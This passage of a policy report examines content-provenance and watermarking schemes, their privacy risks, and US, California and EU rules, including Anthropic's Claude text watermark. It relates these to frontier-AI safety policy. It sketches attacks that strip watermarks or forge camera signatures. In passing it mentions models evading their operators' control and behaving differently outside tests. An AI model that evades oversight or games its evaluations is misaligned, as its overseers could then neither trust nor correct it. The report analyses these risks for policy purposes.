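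For all 60 combinations, the study also assumes that a company generated and signed the content in a secure data centre. An ordinary offline camera provides less assurance because its owner can physically access the hardware and try to extract the key or feed the camera false data, as the Nikon case illustrates. The study recommends that manufacturers build protected chips, called secure enclaves, into their devices. Until they do, the method is more reliable for AI images from large companies than for the photographs that people most want to authenticate.

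Young and colleagues then describe how "reversal" attacks could exploit the tools. In the simplest example, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI editor to change an insignificant detail. The editor truthfully records that AI modified the picture. A platform that reduces this record to an "AI" label will make the whole photograph look fake. Microsoft proposes showing the original picture next to the edited one and marking the region that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

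In the opposite attack, someone removes the manifest and watermark from an AI image, then signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A thorough validator will reject the image if the theft has been reported and the trust list is current. Otherwise the image can pass even Microsoft's high-confidence test. Both attacks are worked scenarios that the study did not test on viewers, but the first needs only a common editing tool, and the Nikon images came close to the second.

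### Adoption, display and belief

Few of these safeguards matter for an image that carries no mark. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites, found that only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-type labelling. Someone who wants an unmarked image therefore has many generators to choose from. The share of images that carry a mark could still differ from these figures, because a few services may produce most images. On the camera side, Leica, Nikon, Canon, Sony and Google have released products or firmware with C2PA support.

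Platforms then have to keep the record and show it. Young and colleagues found that platforms display provenance in very different ways, which makes it hard for viewers to interpret. They ask platforms to preserve the details of edits and let users download the full manifest. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Android users can now press and hold a picture in Google Messages, tap "Info" and look for a section on how it was made. This may help people who already have doubts about a picture, but it will do less for people who don't think to check.

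There is less evidence on how such displays change beliefs than on the technology. NIST cited research in which flawed provenance information reduced trust in honest media, which is a reason to take the validator failures seriously. Arizona's unaltered image now produces that sort of flawed result, and a voter could easily read an expired signature as a sign of tampering. If missing credentials come to look suspicious, that would hurt witnesses who film abuses on phones that cannot sign. The Microsoft team left detailed user studies to later work and urged C2PA and its members to conduct them.

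### Privacy and the opt-in reply

Witnesses may also have reasons to avoid credentials. WITNESS, a human rights group that belongs to C2PA, examined the danger in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. In one of its scenarios, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes at length, a documentary filmmaker's distributors require C2PA software. During setup she enters her name, email address and country. By default the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu. When she later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file includes her name.

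The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires no hacking or malfunction. WITNESS also warns that a government could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry credentials. The specification could support this without any change. The group generally favours AI transparency rules but objects to how companies and regulators might implement them.

C2PA responds that participation is voluntary. C2PA (2025) describes its aim as "global, opt-in" adoption that respects privacy and human rights, and its own assessment of possible harms draws on WITNESS's work. The specification also lets people redact statements. But World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that individual products could override these protections. "Opt-in" adoption can also leave individuals with little choice in practice, as in the filmmaker's case, where her distributors chose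 the software and its maker chose the default. Software would protect users better if it left identity out unless they added it to a particular file.

Signed metadata can still compromise privacy after the name is removed. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared the WITNESS research with the full security audit. The auditors had shown that even when a device uses a new certificate for each photograph, details such as software versions and the order of edits can link the pictures to one another. Checking a file also carries risks, because validators that require an upload receive the whole file, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Some validators that run on the user's device still contact a server every minute, which reveals how long an investigator spends on a file.

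McCollum suggests that expiring signatures may limit how far back anyone could build a reliable profile from credentials. This does little to protect the filmmaker, because her name stays readable in the file after the signature stops validating.

Cryptographers are working on ways for signers to prove less about themselves. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026), who also worked on the Microsoft study, considers a photographer who documents abuses under a hostile government. The photographer wants to prove an affiliation with a news agency such as Reuters without revealing a name. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer, because a court or government could then force it to do so. Paquin describes options that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In each, viewers would have to rely on the organisation's reputation because they could not check the photographer's.

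## How the agenda relates to frontier-AI safety policy

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Policy on these models mostly concerns what they could do or help people do, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or evading human control. The usual precautions are to test models before release, report the results to government and guard the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Watermarks and signed metadata apply to pictures or text that a model has already produced. US policy nevertheless addressed the two subjects together from 2023.

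### The 2023 voluntary commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, note that the commitments explicitly target frontier models, meaning models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would test such models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves, and would restrict access to unreleased weights.

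In the fifth commitment, companies agreed to develop robust provenance records or watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to check whether content came from their own systems. The record or watermark had to identify the service or model but not the user. The commitment excluded text, as well as content that nobody would mistake for reality.

Limiting the voluntary commitments to frontier models made more sense for testing than for provenance, because an ordinary image generator can produce fakes that fool people. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, with DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

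*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 eventual signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Provenance had the highest average, 92%, and security for model weights the lowest, 17%. Part of the gap arises because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did make them still averaged about 84%, and only Apple scored zero. Companies also have good reason to publicize their watermarks and keep their weight security private. A high provenance score shows that a company documented its marking tools, but not that the marks would survive an attack.

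### Two kinds of rule in one chapter

Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110 is in the same chapter as section 4.2, on the safety and security of AI technology, but the two sections have little else in common. Section 4.2 dealt with dual-use foundation models, which are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health.

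| | Section 4.2 | Section 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Powerful models and large computing clusters | Synthetic content, and the government's own content of any kind |
| Harms named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, loss of confidence in official content |
| Trigger for models | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences), until Commerce set other criteria | None based on size or capability |
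| Who had to act | Companies | Federal agencies |
| Force | Mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act | A report, then guidance |

A small voice-cloning model could produce the kind of content section 4.5 covered while falling far below the threshold in section 4.2, and a model that gave expert help with a pathogen could exceed that threshold without making a deceptive picture. The order does little to explain why it pairs the two sections. Its general principle on safety covers testing models and then labelling their output, with all of this described as a "vital foundation" for addressing AI's risks.

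The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST after the order, also worked on both frontier-AI safety and synthetic content. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their models for risks. In November 2024 it released the final version of NIST AI 100-4, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The network included bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its early agenda covered both synthetic content and the testing of foundation models, and its backers announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

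### What became of section 4.5

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, two months after NIST finished AI 100-4. Neither the Commerce Department's guidance on tools nor OMB's instructions to agencies appears to have been published. Section 4.5 therefore produced a survey of techniques and a vocabulary, but no federal programme for labelling official content.

Frontier policy lost more from the rescission, because section 4.2 had placed actual duties on companies. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments survived, though nobody had created a way to monitor them.

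The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats synthetic media and frontier-AI safety separately. It discusses synthetic media mainly as a problem for the courts, where someone might submit a fabricated recording as evidence. It recommends that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark, and that the Justice Department help shape evidence rules for suspected deepfakes. The plan gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

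Federal interest in synthetic media had thus shifted from recording provenance to examining suspicious files. This suits courts, which often receive recordings without provenance data and have time to call an expert, but it does not help someone who sees an unmarked picture on a phone.

Congress has legislated on one kind of harm, the publication of intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes this a crime, including when the images are AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported in mid-2026 that neither chamber had considered a bill on AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse.

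### Binding duties in California and Europe

California and the European Union have gone further, and both now oblige AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California's AI Transparency Act and Article 50 of the EU AI Act begin to apply |
| 30 September 2026 | California widens its act to providers of any size |
| 2 December 2026 | EU deadline for marking output from systems already on the market before August |
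| 1 January 2027 | California's duties for large online platforms begin |
| 1 January 2028 | California's duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin |

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the California act as a comprehensive disclosure regime. The act at first covered only providers with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000, an urgency statute, removed that threshold (CalMatters, 2026). A provider must now embed a hidden disclosure in any image, video or audio that its system creates or substantially alters, as far as technically feasible; text is exempt. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure, or direct people to someone else's.

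SB 1000 also ended the duty to offer users a visible label. Legislators reasoned that people lose trust when a visible label and a hidden record disagree. But viewers cannot see a hidden record, as the Partnership on AI had warned NIST, so the act now depends more on platforms to show what the record contains. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, platforms' duties start in 2027. Duties for recording devices start in 2028 and extend the scheme to genuine photographs.

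Article 50 of the EU act requires providers to mark synthetic text, as well as audio, images and video, so that machines can recognise it. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that amendments adopted in July 2026 gave providers of existing systems until December to add the marks. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply, Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports. Josh Becker, the state senator behind the California act, worked with officials who were helping to develop the EU code, according to his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

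California and the EU both regulate content marking separately from frontier AI. California regulates frontier developers through a separate law, SB 53, which it passed in the same 2025 session as the bill that expanded the transparency act (EPIC, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue (DeepLearning.AI, *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*). The EU covers both subjects in the AI Act, but in different chapters. Enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models formally began on the same day that Article 50 began to apply (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*).

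The federal government may try to override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and for action against what it calls the most onerous state laws, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* explains that the Commerce Department must list such laws, particularly those that require altered outputs or compel disclosures. That description could cover laws requiring hidden labels on images as well as laws requiring safety reports from frontier developers. The order does not itself invalidate any state law.

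The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that by 22 June 2026 the Justice Department had set up a task force to sue states, but Commerce had not published its list. In March, the White House had also asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws, according to Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality* (2026). Frontier bills seem to have faced the most pressure so far. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes how Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier bill after the White House intervened, while states could go ahead with child-protection rules for companion chatbots. According to Bloomberg Law, California's transparency act could also draw a federal challenge.

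### Anthropic's text watermark

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers text, so it affects how frontier language models generate text. In *How Claude's text watermark works*, Anthropic (2026) announced on 14 August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act. The watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. Anthropic was one of about 190 signatories of the EU code.

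News of the watermark had already leaked through a help page. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) warned readers on 11 August that the mark would stay in their text wherever it was used. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that readers see no label and users cannot turn the mark off.

Users outside Europe asked why a European law should affect them. Anthropic replied that it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region and would keep looking at alternatives. On quality, it reported that internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cited an experiment in which Google watermarked some of its Gemini models' answers to real users and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings. On privacy, it said that the mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation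 or the conversation. These answers are plausible given how the method works, but the evidence on quality comes from the two companies that use it.

Anthropic's watermark is less useful to writers who use Claude as an editor. It attaches only to words that Claude chooses, so a proofread essay may carry too little of it to detect. A translation carries it throughout, even if a person wrote every sentence of the original. Anthropic acknowledges that detecting the watermark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, a distinction that a teacher or employer could easily miss. In early December 2026 the detector was still in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Someone wrongly accused of passing off Claude's work as their own could not simply run the check themselves.

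The same page lists watermarked models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable. A frontier company is therefore watermarking weak and strong models alike, under a transparency law that applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

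### Does provenance belong to frontier safety?

Few people have argued directly about whether provenance belongs to AI safety, and most positions have to be inferred from how governments and companies group the rules. The Biden White House most clearly treated provenance as part of AI safety, combining the two in the commitments and again in the order. The international network of safety institutes did the same in its research agenda. The Action Plan, the California legislature and the EU keep the two separate.

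Provenance and frontier-AI safety policy rely on many of the same institutions, which is a practical argument for combining them. NIST needs people who can design tests for both watermark detectors and models' knowledge of pathogens, and the same companies have to cooperate on both. Provenance duties are also easier to check. An official in California can generate an image, crop it, and run the provider's tool to see whether the disclosure is still there. Testing whether a company's precautions would stop a model from evading control is much harder, because the model may behave differently outside the test. A government that wants experience in holding AI companies to technical rules could reasonably start with provenance.

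Another argument concerns misuse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in its analysis *SB 1000*, names deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation as the harms at stake. More capable models can make such material more convincing and cheaper to produce. Testing before release will not prevent all of it, so society needs ways to deal with the rest. Marking content helps mainly against careless users, since determined users can remove the mark or choose a generator that adds none.

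The argument is weaker for the main harms that frontier policy addresses. A watermark does not make instructions for producing a pathogen any less effective. Anthropic says Claude's watermark is generally sparser in computer code, so it is likely to be faint in a program written to break into a network, one of the outputs that frontier testers worry about most. If a model evaded its operators' control, the damage would come from what it did on their systems, whether or not anyone could later identify its prose. A watermark might help investigators identify which company's model was involved, but Claude's would not identify the user.

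Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a different objection. *SB 1000*, an August 2026 essay for software developers that shares its title with the committee's analysis, argues that users of such a model could remove the watermarking step in an afternoon. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, warned in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* that an earlier California provenance bill, AB 3211, could hamper open-weight models. The bill would have required every generative system to keep a database of digital fingerprints of potentially deceptive output. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* quotes, Ball called this "flatly impossible" for the makers of open-weight models, who cannot see what other people generate with them.

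The same problem affects other safeguards that developers build into a model. Section 4.6 of the executive order sought advice on open-weight models partly because people can remove their safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests. The objection therefore applies to some other frontier measures as well as provenance, but not to testing a model before release, which can inform the decision whether to publish the weights.

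AB 3211 defines synthetic content in nearly the same words as Biden's order, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3211*. The bill also provides the best-documented case of a company treating content provenance and frontier-AI safety differently. OpenAI backed it in August 2024. Tong (2024), in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that new technology and standards could help people understand where online content came from. Days earlier, Kwon had written to another legislator to oppose SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of some advanced models. ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024) summarises the objection as being that SB 1047 put California's position as a world technology leader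 at risk.

The two letters are compatible, since OpenAI's view that frontier regulation should be federal did not rule out accepting state rules on labels. OpenAI also had less to lose from AB 3211, because it already belonged to C2PA's steering committee and kept the weights of its main models private, so the bill's hardest requirements would have applied to others. It is unclear from the letters which consideration mattered more. Either way, a company's support for provenance rules is poor evidence that it supports frontier rules. AB 3211 was never enacted, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

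Ball's *Turning a Blind Eye* observes that much of AB 3211 came back a year later in the bill that expanded the transparency act, including provisions on open-source developers and model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face. From 1 January 2027, that bill bars hosting sites from knowingly offering a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. The August essay warned that removing the million-user threshold would extend this ban to models from anyone. SB 1000 did remove the threshold, though its final text softened another provision that had alarmed open-source developers. A provider who learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosures may now notify the licensee instead of ending the licence.

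The enacted text still requires a disclosure that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as that is technically feasible. It may not be feasible at all for a model whose users control the weights. Depending on how regulators and courts read the feasibility condition, open-weight developers could be largely exempt from the requirement or unable to publish their models lawfully in California.
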